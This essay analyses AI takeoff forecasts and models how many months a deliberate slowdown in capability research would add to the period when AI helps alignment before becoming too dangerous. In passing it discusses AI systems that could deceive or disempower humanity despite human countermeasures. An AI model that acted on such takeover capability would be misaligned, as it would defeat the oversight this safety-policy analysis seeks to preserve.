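# How much time a deliberate AI slowdown would buy for alignment, according to takeoff models

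## Takeoff models and their full-speed assumption

A takeoff model is a quantitative forecast of how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Takeoff here means the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some forecasters expect it to last years and others months. The difference matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, because alignment has to keep pace with the systems it applies to. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI risk to different expectations of takeoff speed. There is little reason to slow down AI development if takeoff is slow enough, but in a faster takeoff Cotra would welcome a slowdown that gave the world a year or two to absorb one wave of technology before the next.

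Forecasters built these models mainly to estimate dates, so they assumed that developers would go as fast as their chips, staff and money allow. In 2026, some of these forecasters began to ask what happens when a developer chooses to go slower.

### What drives AI progress

An AI developer has two resources to allocate, computing power ("compute") and labour. Training compute is used for the large run that produces a new model, while experiment compute is used for smaller runs in which researchers test ideas. Labour used to come only from people, but part of it is now automated labour, done by AI systems that write code and analyse results. Automated labour also uses compute, because those systems run on chips.

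AI labour cannot simply replace experiments, so a modeller has to assume how easily it can substitute for compute. That assumption also determines how much a cut in experiment compute would slow a developer down. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds a good chance that compute does not become a bottleneck until a late stage, since labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than in the industries economists have measured. The essay also presents the sceptics' argument that machine learning is an empirical field, so someone has to run the experiments, and past some point having more AI systems ready to code the next one makes no difference.

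To add the contributions together, modellers use a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency rises when a new method reaches the same capability with less compute. If a developer triples its training compute and finds methods that need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises ninefold.

Software efficiency improves through research, and the usual equation for that comes from the economics of growth:

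dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × E^λ

S is software efficiency and E is research effort, which combines labour and experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, since doubling the staff seldom doubles the pace. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, λ/β, is the returns to research, r. When r is above 1, automated progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips.

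While people did the research, total research effort (E) grew because companies hired staff and bought hardware. Once models do research too, E also depends on their capability score (S). *Updates from METR report* (Tom Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a higher S means more AI research labour, which raises E, which raises S again. Davidson's key question about an intelligence explosion is whether this loop accelerates over time with compute held fixed.

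### The milestones

Capability rises more or less smoothly in the simulations, so forecasters mark milestones along the curve. The earliest relevant one is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI capable enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a hypothetical choice, so a company could have an AC and still employ all its engineers.

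Besides coding, research requires choosing directions, selecting experiments and drawing the right lessons from the results, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can code and has enough research taste that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in law, medicine and machine learning.

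Other writers measure takeoff between different points, which makes their figures hard to compare. The classic definition is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms imprecise and would rather count how many years of ordinary progress in batteries, materials or robotics occur in each calendar year after AI automates the science.

### Davidson's model of 2023

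In 2020, Cotra estimated when AI would transform the economy, based on how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain. The median estimate was 2050. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, also known as the Full Takeoff Model, kept the comparison with the brain and added AI's effect on its own development.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model works. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing a fifth of them to doing all of them. At each moment in the simulation, the share of tasks already automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine the research effort. An equation of the kind above converts this effort into software efficiency, which is multiplied by training compute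 to give effective compute. The new level of effective compute then lets AI automate more tasks. The output is a path of automation over time, which shows when AGI arrives and how long the last stretch takes.

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that Cotra and Davidson were close on company spending and the price of computation but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the 30% they had expected. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

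### The AI Futures Model and its 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its own model in December 2025. Its inputs are projections of the leading developer's compute and human workforce, plus parameters such as how fast AI research taste improves. The group acknowledges that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It therefore runs the model many times with different values, which produces a range of trajectories for AI's ability to automate and accelerate software research, with a date for each milestone.

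Each trajectory passes through three stages. The first ends at AC, when AI can do all of the coding. Between AC and SAR, automated coding speeds up experiments while AI research taste catches up with that of the best human. The length of this stage depends on how good AI research taste was at AC and how much the supply of experiment compute limits the work. After SAR, AI systems do the research alone. Some simulated runs then reach superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades until more compute arrives. TED-AI falls within this last stage, and the group calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

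The first version dated AC by extrapolating the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The method's weak point was that the date depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that governs whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

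*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) kept the method but shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, moved his median forecast for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The larger revision came in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two further ways of dating AC, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters prefer the uplift method. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months,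 and puts AC in May 2028. The full model also accounts for acceleration along the way, and the forecasters then adjust its output by judgement. Their final medians for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Kokotajlo's median thus moved by about two years in under eight months, and three people who share a model still differed by more than two years. The effect of a slowdown of a year or so would be hard to detect given uncertainty of that size. It is easier to study inside the model, by running the same parameters with and without the slowdown and comparing the dates.

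### Where full speed enters

No single equation contains the full-speed assumption. It comes in through the inputs, and through decisions that the simulated developer never gets to make.

The full-speed assumption is clearest in how the models treat compute. In the AI Futures Model, the modellers project the leading developer's compute supply year by year, allowing for limits on chip production, investment and energy. The simulation follows that projection however dangerous the developer's AI systems have become. In Davidson's model, automated hardware research also leads to better chips, but compute growth still depends on a forecast of what companies will be willing to spend. A modeller can in principle represent a cap on compute by entering a lower projection. The first version of the AI Futures Model was poorly suited to this because it left out the time needed to retrain models with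 new algorithms during takeoff. The August revision explicitly simulates the leading model's training run, which made takeoff somewhat slower. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this change also lets the group estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

Another input is the research share, which is the fraction of a developer's compute that goes to capability research. Capability research is work that makes future models more capable, including experiments, training and the AI labour behind them. The modellers fix the research share in advance, based on assumptions about how AI companies behave, so a simulated company cannot respond to reaching AC by moving half of its compute to safety research.

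In takeoff models, developers also start using each new AI model immediately. The share of coding tasks that AI can do depends only on effective compute, so research speeds up as soon as a better AI model exists. Real companies can hold a model back, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has promised to do so for 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes that promise with scorn.

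The forecasters correct the model's output by hand, but their corrections concern what is technically possible and don't account for a developer who could go faster but chooses not to. Lifland shortens takeoff because the model omits the automation of hardware research and production. Halstead sets a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the runs to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks.

For some time, the group was inconsistent about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the forecasters were in practice assuming no such slowdowns. In August the group decided that all of its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates are not unconditional predictions. The group considers this more informative than guessing how much slowdown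 there will be, and it does give everyone else a clean baseline.

### The full-speed forecast of November 2026

The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), says SAR will likely arrive at some point in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". It puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the shift was METR's estimate of how much AI is already accelerating progress at Anthropic.

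They used several methods to reach the forecast. A linear extrapolation of AI research taste gives SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat parameter uncertainty. An exponential extrapolation of the labour uplift that companies report gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, but the median is later if the runs must also match the slower pace of May 2026. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the broad conclusion.

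In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, and says collective action to pace or pause development would lengthen these timelines.

Lifland and the other forecasters think companies are not on track to align an SAR, and that if one is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause frontier development or substantially slow it. They present the full-speed date as a reason to pause or slow down.

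### An extra year or two

By then the idea had support inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full. By one count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's. The signatories do not call for a slowdown now, but argue that society may need the option to buy time and that competition keeps any single company or country from taking that option alone.

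A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described possible tools of this kind in *How to pace the US frontier*. They define pacing as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. They propose a temporary halt to improving frontier models, minimum allocations of compute to customers and to safety work, a rule that only older models may do AI research, and a legal ceiling on risk.

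Then in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), put a length of time on the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He argues that this was not so in 2023, when others first called for a pause, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. Studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and Amodei considers them an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong and how to build AI well. On this argument, how much an extra month helps alignment research depends on which models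 researchers can study during it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than one or two, even allowing for the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

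Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time alignment needs, and a takeoff model cannot settle that. A developer that wants more time can stop a training run, spend less compute on capability research, keep a new model away from that research for a while, or move chips and automated researchers to safety work. Takeoff models can help estimate how many months each of these choices would gain, and how many of those months the developer could use before its rivals caught up.

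## What it means for a slowdown to buy time

The July open letter has been signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, by the latest count on its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories do not say at what stage of AI development the option to "buy time" should be used, and the value of that time for alignment depends heavily on the stage.

Buying time can mean three things. A slowdown can delay a dangerous capability by some months. It can lengthen the controllable period, which is the time between when AI becomes useful for alignment research and when it becomes too dangerous to rely on. Or it can increase how much safety work people and AI systems complete during that period.

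Suppose that at full speed AI becomes useful for alignment research in January 2028 and too dangerous to rely on in January 2029. The controllable period, when AI is useful but not yet too dangerous, then lasts 12 months. If the developer stops all capability research during 2027, both dates come a year later and the period still lasts 12 months. If the developer instead waits until the middle of 2028 and then stops for a year, AI becomes useful on the original date and the period lasts 24 months. Dangerous AI arrives in January 2030 either way. In general, a slowdown lengthens the controllable period only if it delays the end more than the start, and the difference between the two delays is the time gained.

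The halt in 2027 is still useful because it gives governments another year to prepare and human researchers another year to work on alignment, though without much help from AI. But a forecast that dangerous AI will come 12 months later isn't enough to tell us how much AI could help with alignment during the extra year.

The amount of safety work depends on how long the controllable period lasts and how much gets done each month. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares two ways of using compute during a pause in capability research. If the lab gives all its compute to customers, Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate, since the lab still learns from studying its deployed models. If the lab moves the freed compute to safety research, knowledge grows at 2.16 times the usual rate. Two pauses of the same length, at the same point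 in takeoff, can therefore differ more than fourfold in the safety knowledge they produce.

A slowdown can buy time without lowering the risk of catastrophe, because the lab also operates powerful models during the extra months. In Gan's model, a lab that slowed down but learned nothing about safety could end up at higher risk.

### The controllable period

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls nearly the same stretch of development the "sweet spot". During it, frontier AI systems are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to deal with the alignment problem, but unable to disempower humanity given human countermeasures. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of such systems. They could also strengthen cybersecurity, watch for rogue AI activity, forecast risks and help countries verify agreements. Some of these uses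 may require less capable AI than alignment research does, so the sweet spot could begin earlier for them.

The zone is a range of capabilities, and its length in months depends on how fast AI crosses it. A developer can also lengthen the controllable period without slowing down, by improving countermeasures so that AI stays controllable up to a higher level of capability. AI labour can help with that too.

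Carlsmith is not confident that the sweet spot exists, because any AI good enough to help might already be able to take over. Even if it exists, it might be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it, or researchers might fail to get useful work out of the systems in it. Of these problems, a slowdown addresses only the speed at which developers pass through. Carlsmith also worries that AI will learn to automate capability research much earlier than safety research, in which case much of takeoff would be over before AI reached the sweet spot.

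Some evidence suggests that AI has already begun to do safety research. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Over a similar period of five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The company could measure progress on this one problem, but much of alignment research is harder to score. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of evaluating AI's safety work among the main objections to relying on it.

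### The pace equation

To estimate how many months a slowdown adds, and where in takeoff they fall, a model has to include a developer who can choose to go slower. Gan's does, and it is much simpler than the AI Futures Model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes one lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability, written F, is an index that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder (AC) to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). It grows at this pace:

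dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, which grows over time, and x is the share used for capability research, so xK is the compute available for that research. The exponent ε, the compute elasticity, sets how strongly the pace responds to research compute. If ε is one half, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, and halving it reduces the pace to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its previous level.

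The remaining term, φ(F), is the research productivity of a model with capability F. It represents AI's contribution to its own development, since a better model does research faster with the same compute. The equation has much the same form as the one for software efficiency in the previous section.

In Gan's scenario, the lab at full speed spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Takeoff lasts 18 months and compute doubles every six months, so compute grows eightfold. With an elasticity of one half, that growth makes research √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. A model at TED-AI also does research ten times as fast as one at AC, so research ends up about 28 times as fast as it began.

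Progress is therefore very uneven. The lab takes 15.1 months to get halfway from AC to TED-AI and less than three months to cover the other half. If AI becomes useful for alignment only at the halfway point, and too dangerous at TED-AI, the controllable period at full speed lasts less than three months.

### The research clock

Gan derives the dates under a slowdown by separating the two sides of the pace equation. Dividing by φ(F) gives

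dF/φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt

Adding up both sides from the start of takeoff gives

∫ dF/φ(F) = ∫ (xK)^ε dt

The left side depends only on the capability the lab has reached. The right side is the research capacity it has accumulated by a given date. The lab therefore reaches each capability once it has accumulated a fixed amount of research capacity. Gan calls this the research clock. The research share sets how fast the clock runs, and a slower lab needs more months to reach the same reading.

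The clock removes the need to know φ(F) in detail. The full-speed lab reaches each capability on a known date. To reach the same capability, any other lab in the same position must accumulate as much capacity as the full-speed lab had by that date.

With compute doubling every six months and an elasticity of one half, research capacity doubles every 12 months. Up to a constant factor, the full-speed lab's clock after t months reads

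2^(t/12) − 1

Cumulative research capacity is 0 at AC, 1 unit after a year and 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units, at month 18. Reaching TED-AI therefore takes about 1.83 units.

### Halving the research share

Now suppose that the lab halves its research share at AC, from 50% to 25%, and keeps it there. Its clock runs at 1/√2 of the full-speed rate for the same amount of compute, so it reaches TED-AI at the month T for which

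(1/√2) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83

Multiplying both sides by √2 and adding 1 gives 2^(T/12) = 3.59, so T is 22.1 months. Halving capability research throughout takeoff delays TED-AI by 4.1 months.

If compute did not grow, every capability would take √2 times as long to reach, so takeoff would last 25.5 months instead of 18, a delay of 7.5 months. Compute growth removes almost half of the gain.

The reason is easiest to see at month 18, when the slowed lab has accumulated 71% of the research capacity it needs, with or without growth. Without growth, it accumulates the remaining 29% at the same rate as in its first month, which takes 7.5 months. With growth, it has eight times its starting compute and its clock is running 2.8 times as fast as at AC, so it catches up in 4.1 months.

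Growing compute also limits how long a given cut can delay takeoff. The lab's compute doubles every six months, so if the lab halves the share it spends on research, its research compute stays six months behind where it would have been at full speed. The delay therefore stays below six months, however long takeoff lasts. Gan's formula gives a delay of 2.7 months if takeoff lasts 9 months at full speed and 5.4 months if it lasts 36. To delay takeoff longer, the lab has to make a deeper cut or keep cutting its research share as its compute grows.

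The delay is smallest for the earliest capabilities. AC isn't delayed, because the cut begins there. A capability a quarter of the way to TED-AI arrives 3.1 months late, one at the halfway point 3.7 months late, and TED-AI 4.1 months late. The delay grows more slowly at later capabilities because the slowed lab, which starts at 71% of the full-speed lab's pace, gets closer to that pace. It reaches the halfway point later, so it has about one and a half times as much compute there as the full-speed lab had. Its pace is 88% of the full-speed lab's at that capability and 90% at TED-AI.

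Three quarters of the total delay builds up in the first quarter of the capability range. Lifland and colleagues see the same problem with holding capability research to a constant percentage of compute, which adds most of the extra time at relatively low levels of capability. They would rather have the extra time late in takeoff, when moving too quickly is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

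### Early and late slowdowns

The table uses the research clock to compare the two cases from the start of this section. The equations and settings are Gan's, but Gan does not report this comparison. The table assumes that AI becomes too dangerous to rely on at TED-AI, and it varies the point at which AI becomes useful for alignment. In one case the lab halves its research share at AC, and in the other it waits to do so until AI is useful for alignment.

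| AI becomes useful for alignment at | Controllable period at full speed | Months added by halving research from AC | Months added by halving research once AI is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 18.0 months | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| A quarter of the way to TED-AI | 7.0 months | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Halfway to TED-AI | 2.9 months | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Three quarters of the way to TED-AI | 1.0 month | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If AI becomes useful at the halfway point, a cut that begins at AC delays TED-AI by 4.1 months but adds less than two weeks to the controllable period, because the other 3.7 months come before AI is useful. A cut that begins at the halfway point delays TED-AI by only 1.1 months, but all of that time falls within the controllable period, so it adds almost three times as much useful time as the earlier cut.

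A lab willing to accept the full 4.1-month delay could instead make a much deeper cut later. By the same equations, if it stayed at full speed until the halfway point and then reduced its research share from 50% to just under 7%, TED-AI would again arrive 4.1 months late, and the controllable period would grow from 2.9 months to 7.0.

This supports Carlsmith's argument that anyone with a limited capacity for restraint should use it inside the sweet spot. The advantage disappears if AI is already useful at AC, as the first row shows, and Anthropic's experiment suggests it may be. In that case, a slowdown that started today would fall inside the controllable period, even though AC has not arrived.

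A slowdown before AC has a further disadvantage if AI becomes useful only later. Lifland and colleagues say that starting earlier lengthens the time until AC but lengthens takeoff less. They think this could be good or bad, depending on which capability levels carry most of the risk. They are confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly AC, but disagree about starting today. Some think starting today would clearly be good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good.

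Late months are not always worth more than early ones, however. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan looks for the start date at which a 12-month pause lowers risk the most, assuming the freed compute moves to safety research. If safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff and its results remain valid for stronger models, the best date is immediately at AC, because early knowledge lowers risk for the rest of takeoff. The best date stays the same if productivity triples by the end of takeoff. If instead half of the knowledge loses its value by TED-AI, the best date moves to month 2.1, but the benefit over starting at once is negligible. The best date is much later, at month 9.2, only if both happen together.

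The case for waiting therefore holds only if better models make safety research more productive and findings from weaker models carry over poorly to stronger ones. Amodei's comparison of 2023 models to bacteria implies that both conditions held then. It is less clear that they hold for current models, which Amodei considers well worth studying.

There are also practical reasons to start early. Carlsmith doubts that the amount of restraint available is fixed, since an early slowdown gives people practice in coordination, builds infrastructure and makes later restrictions more politically acceptable. Carlsmith also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last second. Lifland and colleagues add that a government planning to wait for AC may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. Lifland now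 favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China before negotiating an international slowdown.

These arguments concern whether a later slowdown would happen, which the research clock can't measure. If a developer were certain to make the deep cut once AI became useful, it would be better, based on the numbers above, to save most of the delay until then. If there is a substantial chance that the developer never makes the later cut, even a small gain from an early one may be worth having.

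### What the model leaves out

Gan and Carlsmith both treat capability as a single number. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and pointed out that an AI system's safety depends on much besides its capability. A developer might build a system that is unusually useful for alignment but not unusually dangerous, which would lengthen the controllable period in a way that a single number can't represent.

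In the model, rivals don't respond to what the lab does. Gan represents them with a deadline, under which no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan's companion papers relax this assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the pace of AI development as the outcome of a race among labs, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same takeoff model to agreements between countries.

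Compute grows at the same rate however the lab uses it. Gan acknowledges that a lab whose research share is restricted could restore its speed by investing in more chips, which would make the real delay shorter than 4.1 months. A lab with no use for its freed compute would eventually build less, but Gan expects this to happen only after takeoff, since companies commit to most of their compute years in advance. A pause raises a related problem because compute accumulates while research stands still, creating an overhang.

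The basic version also assumes that safety research doesn't advance capability. In practice some of it does, so moving compute from capability research to safety research delays capability by less than the basic version predicts.

All of the numbers are assumptions. The 18 months come from Lifland and colleagues, who gave the figure as an example and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan supports the six-month doubling of compute by citing Anthropic, whose quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. Gan calls this a fast case, and spending is not the same as physical compute. If compute doubled every 12 months and takeoff still lasted 18 months, halving the research share would delay TED-AI by 5.4 months rather than 4.1. With six-month doubling, the delay would be 2.9 months if the elasticity were 0.3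 instead of 0.5, and 5.4 months if the pace were proportional to research compute.

The equation has no separate term for human or automated labour. Better AI researchers raise φ(F), while the chips that run them count towards xK, as do the chips used for experiments and training. Gan's model therefore treats running fewer experiments the same as running fewer AI researchers, whereas the AI Futures Model has separate inputs for the two. Because φ(F) contains all of the feedback from better AI to faster research, the research clock takes the strength of that feedback as given. Halving the research share delays TED-AI by 4.1 months whether the feedback is strong or weak, if takeoff at full speed still lasts 18 months.

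## How returns to research change the months gained

The length of takeoff at full speed also depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research. The returns to research, r, measure the strength of this feedback. When the feedback is stronger, takeoff is shorter, so a slowdown has less time to extend.

### What r measures

Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, are about what happens once AI does all AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r as the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which is all the work done in the field so far. Software counts as doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. If r is 2,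 doubling the total work ever done makes software four times as good.

Once AI does all the research, doubling the software also doubles the research workforce. But ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If it takes exactly twice as much, the doubled workforce finishes in the same time as before, and r is 1. If it takes more than twice as much, r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If it takes less than twice as much, r is above 1 and the doublings get shorter, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

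They work through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware together, but it improves much less in later years. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the general formula:

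next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The exponent p measures how much more gets done when more AI researchers work at once. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate one another's work or compete for the same experiment compute. Eth and Davidson's two cases assume that p is 1, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply a p of about 0.3. At that value, each doubling takes only 9% longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 13% less time if r is 3.

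### A constant cut stretches every takeoff equally

Suppose the stock of chips stays fixed and a developer halves the compute it uses for research throughout takeoff. If the compute elasticity is one half, its pace at any given level of software is 71% of full speed, by the pace equation. Each doubling therefore takes √2, or about 1.41, times as long, and so does takeoff as a whole. The value of r changes how long each doubling lasts, but not this factor.

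The cut does not compound, even though the slowed developer has worse AI researchers than the full-speed developer on any given date. The slowed developer begins the fifth doubling later, but with AI as good as the full-speed developer had when it began the same doubling. The slowed developer needs the same amount of research to complete that doubling, and does it at 71% of the full-speed developer's pace.

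The gain is therefore 41% of the time takeoff would otherwise have lasted, so a faster takeoff gains fewer months. The table illustrates this with invented figures that don't come from either Forethought paper. In the table, software efficiency doubles ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level, and the first doubling takes three months.

| Takeoff | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Approximate r | Length at full speed | Months added by halving research compute | Of which in the last five doublings |
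|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 1.1 times | 0.8 | 47.8 months | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| Steady | The same | 1 | 30.0 months | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Accelerating | 0.8 times | 2.8 | 13.4 months | 5.5 | 1.4 |

The values of r assume p is 0.5, to match the elasticity. At Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3, no value of r could make each doubling more than 19% shorter than the last, so the accelerating takeoff speeds up slightly more than their median allows.

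The last column applies if AI becomes useful for alignment only after five doublings. In that case, the same cut in research compute adds a year of useful time in the slowing takeoff and six weeks in the accelerating one.

The fewer months the slowdown gains, the further the developer falls behind in capability. When a full-speed developer completes its tenth doubling of software efficiency, the slowed developer has completed 7.9 doublings in the slowing takeoff, 7.1 in the steady one and 4.5 in the accelerating one. In the slowing takeoff, a rival that never slowed down would then have software about 4 times as efficient as the slowed developer's, compared with about 46 times in the accelerating takeoff.

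These estimates all assume fixed compute. If compute doubled every six months and the three takeoffs still lasted 47.8, 30 and 13.4 months at full speed, the research clock would give delays of 5.7, 5.1 and 3.5 months. Growing compute removes most of the gain from long takeoffs but much less of it from short ones, so the gain depends far less on r.

The speed at the start of takeoff can matter more than r. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed makes the whole process twice as fast, which halves the months that a given cut adds. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months. Once AI could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, they expect software progress to be 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. At 8 times the speed, the first doubling takes 11 days rather than three months, and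 halving research compute adds 2.5 months in the slowing takeoff, 1.6 months in the steady one and three weeks in the accelerating one. In the steady takeoff, the gain falls from 6.2 months at the slowest speed in their range to 12 days at the fastest, a sixteenfold difference, compared with less than fourfold between the slowing and accelerating rows of the table.

A developer can gain more time in a fast takeoff by deepening the cut as AI improves. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might design policy to keep AI progress at a constant exponential rate. In the accelerating takeoff, that would mean making every doubling take three months. The developer would have to reduce its research compute to 64% of the full-speed level for the second doubling and to less than 2% for the tenth, so it would be cutting most when research was most productive. This would add 16.6 months instead of 5.5,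 and 11.7 of them would fall in the last five doublings.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r with AI doing all the research, so both papers start from data on human research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms with the number of researchers who published on them. Efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider these estimates less relevant to frontier AI than the image-recognition figure.

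Training efficiency is only part of software progress. Eth and Davidson think that improvements made after training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4. But because researchers in all of the historical data were also getting more computing power every year, they lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

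Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time. They double the figure of 1.4 to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. Then they lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the larger machines that new kinds of algorithm need to work. Finally, they expect r to fall as software approaches its limits, which brings the median to 1.2. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60%.

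If r stayed at 1.2 and p were 0.3, the ten doublings in the table would take about 26 months, and halving research compute would add 11 months. That is much closer to the steady takeoff than to the accelerating one. In the full model, r keeps falling, so under the median guess, progress speeds up for a while and then slows once training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

The median depends on a series of judgements, and several of the adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses data on AI labs instead of counts of researchers, and finds that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1, which would reverse the conclusion. Because the estimates fall on both sides of 1, a developer can't tell from historical data whether a constant cut would gain many months or few.

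### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, provides direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

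One estimate is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

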